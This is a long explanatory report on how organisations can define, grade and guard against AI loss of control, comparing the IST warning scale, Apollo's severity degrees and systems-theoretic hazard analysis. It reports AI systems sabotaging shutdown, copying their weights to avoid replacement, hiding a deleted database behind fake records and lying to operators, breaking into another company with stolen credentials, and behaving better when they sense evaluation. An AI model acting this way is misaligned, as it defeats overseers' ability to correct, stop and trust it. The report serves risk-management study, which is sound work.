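# Matching safeguards to AI loss-of-control risk and getting an organisation's stakeholders to agree on the response

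## What loss of control means for an organisation

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, trace the worry to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted a machine that would outdo people at every intellectual task and hinted that it might not tell them how to keep it under control. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes it as a systemic risk that companies under the code have to assess and mitigate. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe both texts and find no single agreed meaning of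 the term in them or in the wider literature. An organisation that builds or uses capable AI therefore has to choose its own definition before it can decide how much protection the risk warrants.

### Agents, developers and deployers

The risk arises mainly with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a programming environment. A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent acts by itself, so its error can take effect before anyone has seen it. How far the error reaches depends on the agent's affordances (the means by which it can affect the world) and its permissions (the authorisations to use them), which Stix and colleagues treat separately. For example, an account with a supplier is an affordance, and authorisation to spend money through it is a permission.

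Responsibility falls on two kinds of organisation, developers and deployers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, defines a developer of general-purpose AI as an entity that creates foundation models, the large models on which many products run. It defines a deployer as an entity that puts AI systems to work, either inside an organisation (internal deployment) or in products for customers and the public (external deployment). One company can be both. The internal deployment that matters most for loss of control is a developer's use of its models in its own research, code and infrastructure, because an agent there may be working on the systems that train and monitor it. A deployer that rents a model can cut the agent off from its own accounts and files, but it usually cannot retrain the model, and it learns about changes to the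 model only if the supplier gives notice.

### Three definitions

RAND, the American research organisation, published one of the earlier definitions in July 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) emphasises severity, defining loss of control as situations in which human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

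The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large international panel of experts, emphasises recovery in its definition of loss of control. The first edition (2025) defined it as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, the last condition is instead that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The newer wording covers cases where people know how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the 2026 definition for a framework on managing such incidents, which it suits because the framework is about containing catastrophes.

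The third definition comes from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. They describe a hypothetical state in which an AI system diverges so far from authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse undesired outcomes. This definition also depends on whether control can be recovered, but specifically by the operator. Suppose that an agent has escaped all of its deployer's controls, but the developer can still switch the model off. IST's definition applies because the operator has lost control. The definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* does not apply, because it requires the system to be outside *anyone's* control and the developer still has some.

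In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of confusion to writers discussing loss of control at length without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always belongs to somebody and exists at some level, so one group can lose it while another keeps it. The definition is very broad, and a company could hardly use it to decide when to raise an alarm. Chin and colleagues accept that, by this definition, people have long been losing control through systems far below superintelligence. Still, a company's policy has to answer the two questions the definition raises, which are whose control is at stake and at what level.

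Loss of control can happen without an AI system resisting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine human control and those in which people passively cede it. In a company, for example, staff might approve an agent's requests by the hundred and stop reading them. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili describes loss of control in 2026 as a gradual erosion of human oversight that is already happening, whereas the report she co-wrote calls it a "hypothetical state". Both descriptions can be right only if the erosion is the process that leads to that state.

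### One small event, several answers

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. Suppose such an agent is comparing laptop prices through an account that can also place orders. It finds a discount that ends within the hour and places the order. A monitoring tool flags the purchase, an employee cancels it ten minutes later and revokes the agent's access, and the company loses nothing.

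Whether the company has just had a loss of control depends on which definition it uses, and there are more than the three above. The web page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* opens with a shorter version of IST's own definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the definition in the EU code. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal included another in their September 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In October 2026 three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the term.

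| Wording | What decides the case | Does the laptop order count? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as adopted by Gruetzemacher | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No. It took ten minutes |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails, with potentially catastrophic consequences | No. The stakes were a few laptops |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome | No. An employee reversed it |
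| Web page of the Institute for Security and Technology | The system diverges from authorised constraints | Yes |
| EU code of practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not by itself; repeated cases might |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The system breaks operators' rules or exceeds its intended scope, among other grounds | Yes |
| US agencies' "control incident" | Significant uninstructed actions compromise the operator's limits | Probably |

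The last row turns on the word "significant". Unauthorised financial transactions are among the agencies' examples, which suggests that the order qualifies. Had the payment system refused it, the event would more likely be what they call a near-miss, something that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. The cause matters as well. If the supplier's web page had contained hidden text telling the agent to buy, the agencies would treat the purchase as instructed by an adversary and therefore not primarily a control incident, although the invoice would look the same. (Their full term is "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, which a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write in place of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. It implies nothing about how intelligent the agent is.)

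The same confusion affects published counts. The Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring group set up with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, had recorded more than 1,600 "loss of control incidents" in 2026, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, a Croatian news item that relays the Guardian. The Observatory counts cases that users post on the social network X and that show clear signs of deceptive or manipulative behaviour. Most did no serious harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who use the term for a far more severe state, wrote in February that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. The two claims are about different things, but an executive who reads both could reasonably conclude that one of them is wrong.

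The definition a company writes into its policy determines when staff respond. The strictest definition would raise the alarm only once little could still be done. The Senate bill's definition would summon the crisis team for the laptops, and the team would soon stop responding. Stix and colleagues warn about this kind of "crying wolf", and add that false alarms feed scepticism about the real threat. Borrowing an existing procedure does not solve the problem either. An agent's unauthorised transaction is not necessarily a reportable data breach, as Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) points out, so a team working from a data-breach plan may have no rule for when to call the lawyers, what evidence to keep or whether to suspend the system. In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, names the lack of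 a shared definition of an AI incident as one of three problems his firm consistently sees.

A vague definition of loss of control is riskier when outside authorities demand that incidents be reported. On 10 October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told the industry to report cases of out-of-control agents to federal authorities immediately or face consequences, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. The report doesn't make clear whether that instruction would cover the laptops.

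It is probably sensible to use separate terms for different kinds of loss of control. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence systems, distinguishes between an unauthorised action, a failed intervention and a system that nobody can bring back under control. A company can log and study unauthorised actions, such as the laptop order, without declaring an emergency. Failed interventions deserve the most attention, because they are when the organisation first knows that its commands no longer work, and because staff can test for them in advance by ordering an agent to stop and checking whether every process it started has stopped too.

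### Safeguards, proportion and two kinds of alignment

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes loss of control less likely or less harmful. For the purchasing agent, a technical safeguard would be an account that cannot make purchases, and an organisational one would be a rule that a named employee approves each order. A safeguard is proportionate when it is strict enough for the assessed risk and no more burdensome than that risk warrants. Requiring two people to sign off on every price comparison would make the purchasing agent pointless, and staff would soon find a way round the rule. The same requirement might be far too weak for an agent that can alter a developer's training code.

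Stakeholder alignment is agreement among engineers, executives, business partners and authorities about how large the risk is and what each of them will do about it. The term can be confusing because "alignment" already has an established meaning in AI safety. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it in their glossary as steering an AI system towards the goals, preferences or ethical principles that a person or group intends, and they call a system that pursues unintended objectives misaligned. The same report also refers to aligning technical and executive stakeholders. A company's leaders may agree or disagree about how to handle a model, whether or not the model itself is aligned.

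Solving alignment would not remove the need for stakeholders to agree on a response. Stix and colleagues argue that aligned AI systems might still occasionally malfunction, and somebody would have to respond.

### What IST hopes a shared scale will do

IST's proposal borrows from military intelligence, where analysts list the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. An indicator is a behaviour that would signal movement towards loss of control, such as an agent acting to avoid shutdown. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues place indications on a warning scale from 0 to 5. They claim that the method lets organisations assess the current risk, adopt proportionate safeguards, and get technical and executive staff to agree on response protocols before critical thresholds are crossed. A response protocol states who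 does what when a threshold is crossed or an incident comes to light.

There is a strong case for agreeing on the response beforehand. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that AI systems act faster than people can respond, and by the time the signs are severe, a system may already be in use at scale. A meeting to decide who may switch it off would come too late. Somani and colleagues' work on emergency planning is consistent with this. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that developers establish escalation protocols and rehearse them.

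The scale itself has not yet been shown to produce such agreement. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on four closed-door discussions with companies and researchers, follow-up interviews and two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. The exercises exposed a gap in how people understood the consequences of loss of control, which supports the case for a common vocabulary. The study did not compare organisations that share a scale with organisations that lack one. IST also left concrete mitigation strategies to later publications, so a company that places itself on the scale still has to work out what protection it needs.

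### The order of the steps

That work has a natural order because each decision depends on an earlier one. The organisation first needs a scale for grading loss-of-control risk, or its engineers and executives will argue about what their words mean. It then assesses one system in the setting where it will run, since the purchasing agent poses a different risk with the company's bank login than without it. The assessment shows how much protection the risk warrants, which the organisation must know before it can judge whether a given set of safeguards is enough or too much.

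The organisation next needs thresholds, which are findings fixed in advance that trigger a stated safeguard or decision. A threshold has no effect unless a particular person has the authority to act on it, so the organisation has to settle who decides and who may overrule whom. It then has to reach agreement with outside parties, because a deployer may need its supplier's technical records to find out what happened, and a regulator may expect a call within hours.

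The incident plan comes last in this order but has to exist before the agent starts work. The three US agencies advise organisations to design their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They also advise organisations to start or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only when leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment.

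## Scales that grade loss-of-control risk

Two research groups have published scales for grading loss-of-control risk. IST's scale, from February 2026, grades the evidence that AI systems are already behaving in ways that could lead to loss of control. Apollo Research's scale, from November 2025, grades how bad an outcome would be and how hard it would be to stop. A company deciding how worried to be about an agent needs to know both, although neither group designed its scale for a single company's agent. There is no settled method, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists loss-of-control risk assessment among its research priorities.

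### Watching for signs

IST borrowed a military method called indications and warning, which emerged in the United States after the Second World War, when analysts wanted to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. Cybersecurity specialists later adapted it for use against hackers. In the version by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, indicators are the behaviours to watch for, and indications are the evidence that those behaviours have occurred.

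The transfer to AI is not exact. The US military defines an indicator as information about an adversary's intention or capability, and nobody can question an AI system about its intentions and rely on the answer. IST therefore defines its indicators as behaviours, though several of the seven still imply a motive:

- Scheming is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by a system that keeps up an appearance of alignment.
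- Manipulation is the targeting of vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings, including pressure on human operators and coordination with other AI systems to get round human control.
- Deception is the systematic creation of false beliefs in people, through false statements or the omission of key information.
- Self-preservation is the avoidance of shutdown, correction or replacement, for instance by concealing errors.
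- Unauthorised resource acquisition is an attempt to obtain outside resources beyond the system's authorisation, such as restricted tools, higher permissions or human helpers.
- Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of an unintended objective that happened to produce good results in training.
- Model and behaviour drift is the gradual weakening of a system's alignment as it goes through repeated deployment, user feedback and unusual cases.

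An experiment with a video game gives an example of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent on levels in which a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end. It had learned to reach that end, which in training had looked the same as learning to collect coins.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already appeared, and they give evidence under eleven headings. Most of it comes from experiments. When the research group Palisade tested whether models would allow a shutdown mid-task, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Other entries are weaker. IST counts insecure code from AI coding assistants as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 files. Some of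 those flaws come from the public code on which the models trained, so they look more like an ordinary quality problem than a step towards losing control.

IST also tags no case with unauthorised resource acquisition, despite the claim that all seven have appeared. Such a case came later, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the agents used stolen or compromised credentials.

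### The warning levels

IST's scale has five warning levels above a baseline of 0. "Production" in the criteria means real use, as opposed to research and testing.

| Level | Name | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1 (green) | Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 (yellow) | Medium | Several research findings converge on one indicator, or isolated incidents occur in production; and/or the behaviour appears in deployment but stays sporadic |
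| 3 (orange) | High | Several production incidents show a consistent pattern; two or more indicators occur together in one system or context; and/or once-sporadic behaviour becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 (red) | Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
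| 5 (black) | Emergency | Control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures fail and harm occurs at scale; and/or a system has pursued misaligned objectives autonomously, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

The most important boundary lies between levels 3 and 4. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, timely intervention can still prevent escalation at level 3 and below, but from level 4 nobody can return the system to a safe state without destructive measures. Verma, a co-author, was more cautious in the Institute for Security and Technology interview about the report, saying that at level 4 the ability to change course "may start to break down". The difference affects what a company should do, because staff should be preparing to wipe the system if correction is already impossible, but should correct it quickly if correction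 is only getting harder.

None of the criteria for level 4 measures whether anyone can still intervene. Incidents can be widespread even if each one is easy to undo, and measurable harm might amount to a day's lost work. Failed correction does not appear among the criteria until level 5. Past recoveries are also a poor guide to whether people can intervene. In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI noted that the eventual end of the Hugging Face break-in does not show that people can reliably keep agents under control, according to Hindustan Times. Testing whether people can stop the system itself would provide better evidence.

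The closed-door discussions behind the scale ran from April to October 2025 and included AI companies, safety researchers, universities and policy groups. Together with the interviews and exercises, they were a sensible way to find out which behaviours worry specialists. They do not show whether two people grading the same case would choose the same level, and the report describes no trial to test this.

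IST takes no formal position on the current level, but by its criteria the field had reached at least level 2 when the report came out. Level 1 applies only while indications stay inside research and evaluations, and IST documents a 2025 incident in production.

### One deleted database, three possible levels

In that incident, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a code freeze (a period in which nobody may change the software), despite explicit and repeated instructions to change nothing. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the assistant then created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the deletion. When its operators questioned it, it falsely told them that they could not roll the change back, which delayed the recovery. IST calls the event "isolated and quickly contained" and tags it with deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming.

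An isolated production incident belongs at level 2. But the case also shows at least two indicators in the same system, which is a criterion for level 3, and it shows three indicators, along with concealment and measurable harm, which are all criteria for level 4. Whether it reaches level 4 is unclear, because IST separates the criteria with semicolons and an "and/or" and doesn't explain how many must hold. If every item before the "and/or" has to hold, a single event cannot qualify, because production incidents also have to be widespread. If any one item is enough, the deletion is above the line where intervention supposedly stops being reversible, even though people reversed the deletion.

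The tags are also a problem because all three largely describe one act, the assistant hiding a mistake. Hiding it from people is deception, IST's definition of self-preservation includes concealing errors, and hiding it covertly while appearing to comply is scheming. Counting indicators is a reasonable way to measure severity only if they are fairly independent, and these are not.

Laboratory findings can also fit two levels. In one set of experiments, several models that believed their developers were about to replace them occasionally copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server or deleted the successor. IST labels this work as both scheming and self-preservation. The behaviour occurred only in the laboratory, which puts it at level 1, but it shows two indicators together, which puts it at level 3.

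Tagging also requires guessing why a system did something. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The behaviour looks like scheming, though OpenAI's safety report tentatively attributed it to training models to resist prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material a model reads), according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An analyst who accepts that explanation might record one indicator, goal misgeneralisation, while a more suspicious colleague might record three. IST's scale has no equivalent of the US agencies' term "near-miss", which suits this case better because staff can apply it by asking what could have happened.

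The ambiguity probably comes from the systems that IST took as models. These include the UK's terrorism threat levels, which grade the situation of a whole country, and the US government's Cyber Incident Severity Schema, which grades single incidents. IST's criteria mix the two approaches, listing "widespread production incidents", which describes the whole field, alongside "three or more indicators in a single case". An organisation using the scale would do better to grade the state of the field and single incidents separately.

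### What a record of incidents can miss

IST's levels depend on what people have already observed, so they can miss a new model's abilities if no incident has revealed them yet. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* assesses capability instead. It finds early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). The two approaches can give opposite answers, because a highly capable model that has spent a month inside a laboratory may have no incidents, while a much weaker one with millions of users may have hundreds. A company about to switch to a new model faces this problem, since the incidents on record came from older models.

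Some of the indicators also describe behaviour that hides the evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models often show awareness that they are being evaluated, and that this makes them act covertly less often. The tests therefore understate how often the same models might act covertly in ordinary use. A green rating could mean either that AI systems are behaving well or that they have deceived the people checking them.

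Incidents can also take months to surface, so anyone grading the field in the meantime is working from an incomplete record. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

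Incident counts in the same article show how loose the criteria are. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents during training or evaluations, and about half of them reached an outside party. The article's own tally is over 80, though its author works for a company with an interest in the problem looking large. IST does not put a number on "multiple" or "widespread", so either total could support level 3 or 4. Read literally, the criteria might even put the incidents at level 1, because the agents were in training or under evaluation.

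Events in 2026 contradicted the assumption behind Level 1 that the effects of an evaluation stay within it. The Hugging Face break-in began as an OpenAI test and compromised another company's production systems for about two and a half days. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that the conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", Hindustan Times reports. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it, according to Eurasia Review. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access and found no resulting harm.

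Such events are better graded by where their effects land than by where they began. On that basis the field is probably at level 3 or above, since agents at several developers have acted outside their limits in similar ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further. According to Hindustan Times, he said in November that "significant loss of control events" are already happening and that agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

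An organisation can learn little about its own exposure from even an accurate grade for the whole field. A retailer whose agent can only read price lists and a developer whose agents can edit training code would both see the same orange level. That level might prompt either of them to check its agents, but what the check should find depends on facts the scale leaves out.

### Apollo's three degrees

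Stix and colleagues grade the outcome, whatever signs preceded it. They distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

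An outcome's place on the scale depends on its severity and its persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt, which involves both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. For example, if an AI system had helped to start an epidemic, switching the system off would not stop the disease from spreading.

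Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They kept passages that explained in detail how events would lead to an outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions, including the EU code's and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's. That left 40 scenarios, of which they judged only 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure and a large war.

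Cost is also how they placed the scenarios on a graph. They converted dollars into a score with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. Stix and colleagues based this boundary on a 2011 US government risk assessment, in which a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Starting from that figure would have made the boundary ten times lower. The upper boundary, where strict loss of control begins, is only illustrative, because Stix and colleagues found no numerical definition of an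 existential catastrophe to base it on.

Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes of the plot because working out the cost of persistence separately proved too difficult, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. They acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but argue that they are close enough for these 12 scenarios. For a company the difference can be important, and a single cost estimate cannot show it. An agent that wipes a disk in seconds and then stops is a severe but brief problem, while one that keeps restarting itself on a forgotten server may do almost no harm and still be very hard to get rid of.

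The plot also contains no small events. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores 71, well above the boundary. The "deviation" region of the graph is therefore empty, although nearly every incident that an ordinary company will ever have would fall there. The scale does not subdivide this region, so a loss of $1 million, which scores 41, and a loss of $1 billion, which scores 61, both count as deviations, although the larger one would ruin most firms.

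The choice of scenarios also affects Apollo's graph. The cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate, as Stix and colleagues point out, so a filter that requires a cost estimate favours that scenario. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain, although IST's working group thought that loss of control might well emerge gradually, as AI systems accumulate influence over social and economic decisions.

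Neither scale includes likelihood. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the probability of any of their scenarios. Tkeshelashvili told the Institute for Security and Technology that her team's findings are "probabilistic and forward-looking", but the levels have no probabilities attached. Risk usually means likelihood combined with consequence, so an organisation that wants to grade risk in that sense has to estimate the likelihood itself.

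Stix and colleagues offer their boundaries as intuitions to help people discuss the subject, not as precise thresholds. They help people in a meeting avoid using the same phrase for a wiped database and the end of humanity. The 2025 database deletion would count as a deviation on their scale, since it cost far less than $1.4 billion and the operators recovered quickly. On IST's scale, the same event can reach level 4 of 5. Both grades are defensible, because the damage was small but the concealment was a bad sign. An organisation should record the damage and the concealment separately, because an average would hide the concealment, which is more worrying.

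### The case for a simple scale

The best reason for a company to use a colour-coded scale, despite its many problems, is that most of the people who have to act on the risk are not specialists. The working group at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) noticed that AI laboratories were absorbed in the specifics of loss of control while policymakers lacked a general awareness of it. Verma argues in the IST interview that policymakers need to know when to pause, take stock and intervene, and which questions to ask specialists, but do not need to master the technical details themselves.

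The same goes for a company's directors. Few of them could judge an experiment on whether a model conceals its reasoning, but any of them can see that a rating has gone from yellow to orange and ask what changed. Whether a case belongs at level 2 or level 3 hardly matters for starting that conversation. Precision becomes necessary when a level is supposed to trigger something expensive, such as withdrawing a product, because two managers who interpret the semicolons in the level's definition differently would give opposite orders.

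The UK's terrorism levels are useful because security staff adjust their protective measures to them, whereas IST has not yet attached safeguards to any of the colours in its figure.

The promised publications on mitigation do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In late June the web page for the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues still described them as forthcoming. Earlier in June the online archive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) listed only two blog posts under "loss of control", neither of them a guide to mitigation. The archive is weak evidence, since it also omits the February report, and IST may have released something since. Even so, a company that adopted the scale when it came out has had to work out its own safeguards for most of a year.

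An official scale may eventually replace both. The practices that the three US agencies published in October recommend severity scoring, according to National Law Review. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May workshop of more than 400 people discussed consistent terminology for classifying incidents.

Until then, a company can fix IST's scale for its own use by adding a page of rules. The rules should specify whether a level describes one incident, one system or the whole field, how many incidents count as "multiple", whether meeting one criterion is enough to raise the level, and how to classify near-misses. Apollo's idea of grading consequences is also worth adding, with cost bands that start at an amount the company would notice, perhaps $10,000, instead of $1.4 billion. For the purchasing agent, the top band might be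 the most it could spend before anyone checked the account.

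## Assessing the risk of one system in one setting

To assess the risk from its agent, a company needs to know what harm the agent could do in the setting where it runs, how that harm could come about, and how likely it is. Staff can work out the first two from the company's accounts, permissions and procedures. The likelihood is harder to judge because it also depends on how the model behaves, and the available measurements of that behaviour are weak.

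Analysts in some fields calculate the probability of an attack by splitting it into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered this approach and rejected it for loss of control. It suits cyberattacks better, because analysts have a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of records. Loss of control has no comparable catalogue and no catastrophic cases to count, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply the missing probabilities.

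Carlucci and colleagues also chose three methods that cover accidents caused by how working parts interact, rather than fault trees and similar methods, which trace an accident back to a part that broke. An agent can do harm while every part works as designed. For example, a monitoring tool may raise its alert on schedule, half an hour after the agent has finished.

### STPA, from losses to causes

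System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents happen when whoever should keep a system within safe limits fails to do so. Carlucci and colleagues apply it to a coding agent that an imaginary AI developer uses on its own software. They base the developer on laws, research and the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They assume that it already monitors its agents, has people review the agents' code and confines at least some agents to sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can reach).

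The analysis begins with losses, outcomes the organisation considers unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six: loss of intellectual property, ethical or safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure. All six are losses to the developer. The researchers left out losses to society because including them would have made the analysis too diffuse, but a company that copies the list should probably add harm to outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

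Carlucci and colleagues next identify eight hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. For instance, an agent might have permissions that its task does not require, or work faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. For each hazard, they write three requirements, covering how to prevent it, how to detect and end it, and how to recover if a loss has already occurred. For excess permissions, the company should grant only what the task needs and revoke any surplus before the agent uses it. If the agent has already used it, staff should undo the agent's changes and remove any accounts or credentials it created.

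Analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. In this example, the software engineer and the safety team both have authority over the agent, and the agent has authority over the code. The engineer can instruct the agent by chat, change its permissions or end its process. The safety team can also end its process, or replace its output with a more trusted model's.

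Each of these orders can be unsafe in the four ways listed in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*: a controller fails to give it when it is necessary, gives it when it is unnecessary, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. For example, the safety team might never send the kill command, might send it to an agent that is working normally, or might send it after the agent has done the harm. An unnecessary kill can interrupt an agent that has deleted the old files but not yet written the new ones, and false alarms make colleagues less willing to act on the next command.

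The last step is to find causes. If the kill command came too late, the safety team may have spotted the problem but had to wait for approval, or the alert may have sat in a queue. Automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code. In other scenarios the command does not stop everything, because the agent has started other processes that keep running, or because the shutdown mechanism depends on the process it is meant to stop. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios, checked them, and used a second instance of the model to condense them into about 30 general types. They warn that using the model may have skewed the list.

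A small company could do the same for its purchasing agent without specialist help. The loss is money, the hazard is an account that can place orders, and the command to study is the one an employee uses to revoke the agent's access. Revoking access took ten minutes in the laptop case. If the agent can place one $1,500 order a minute, a ten-minute delay could lose the company $15,000. If the alert arrives at 6 p.m. and nobody reads it until 8 a.m. the next day, the potential loss is $1.26 million. Both figures depend on the account's limits and the staff rota, so the company can work them out without testing the model.

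### What testing the model would miss

Carlucci and colleagues also used system-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), in which analysts read the documents that describe how an organisation intends to run a system and check whether every task has an owner who receives the necessary information. The team found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies across the developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws. Four tasks had no named owner: maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model if confidence in it drops, and reporting incidents to the regulator.

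By contrast, the documents name an executive who can let staff use a model before its audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the frameworks specify who may expand a model's use but not who may contract it. In their own table, however, the same executive can restrict the scope of deployment, which slightly weakens this point. The clearer gap is that the documents name nobody to pause a model already in use. Developers may have filled these roles without saying so publicly, which only their own staff could check.

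The third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is for finding harm that builds up while everyone does an acceptable job. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways in which this could happen with the coding agent:

- Several controls weaken together. Exceptions to the permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the volume of code grows while the number of reviewers does not. Because the same pressures loosen every control, a problem that gets past one may get past them all.
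- A new model arrives while the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one.
- The agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard against which reviewers judge its later work, so its habitual mistakes start to look normal.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code and end up checking whether the two match, instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time is open to this.

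Tests of the model would not reveal any of these facts about the company. The coding model would get the same score whether or not anyone had the authority to pause it, and whether its reviewers had ten changes to read that day or five hundred. Carlucci and colleagues did not run a conventional model evaluation for comparison, but their argument hardly depends on one.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from documents and have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs in a real company. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts to evade monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues accept that the results depend on who does the analysis. For example, they link a late kill command to excess permissions, unverified output and mismatched safeguards, but not to the hazard of an agent outpacing its overseers, which looks like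 the closest fit. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* cautions that no known method of hazard analysis, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard.

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately do not rank the hazards, because that would require incident histories, monitoring volumes and data on code review, which only the developers have. An organisation that follows their method therefore gets a list of ways things could go wrong. To judge which are likely, it also needs tests of what the model can do, tests of what it tends to do, and records of what it has done in use.

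### Three estimates of one model's ability

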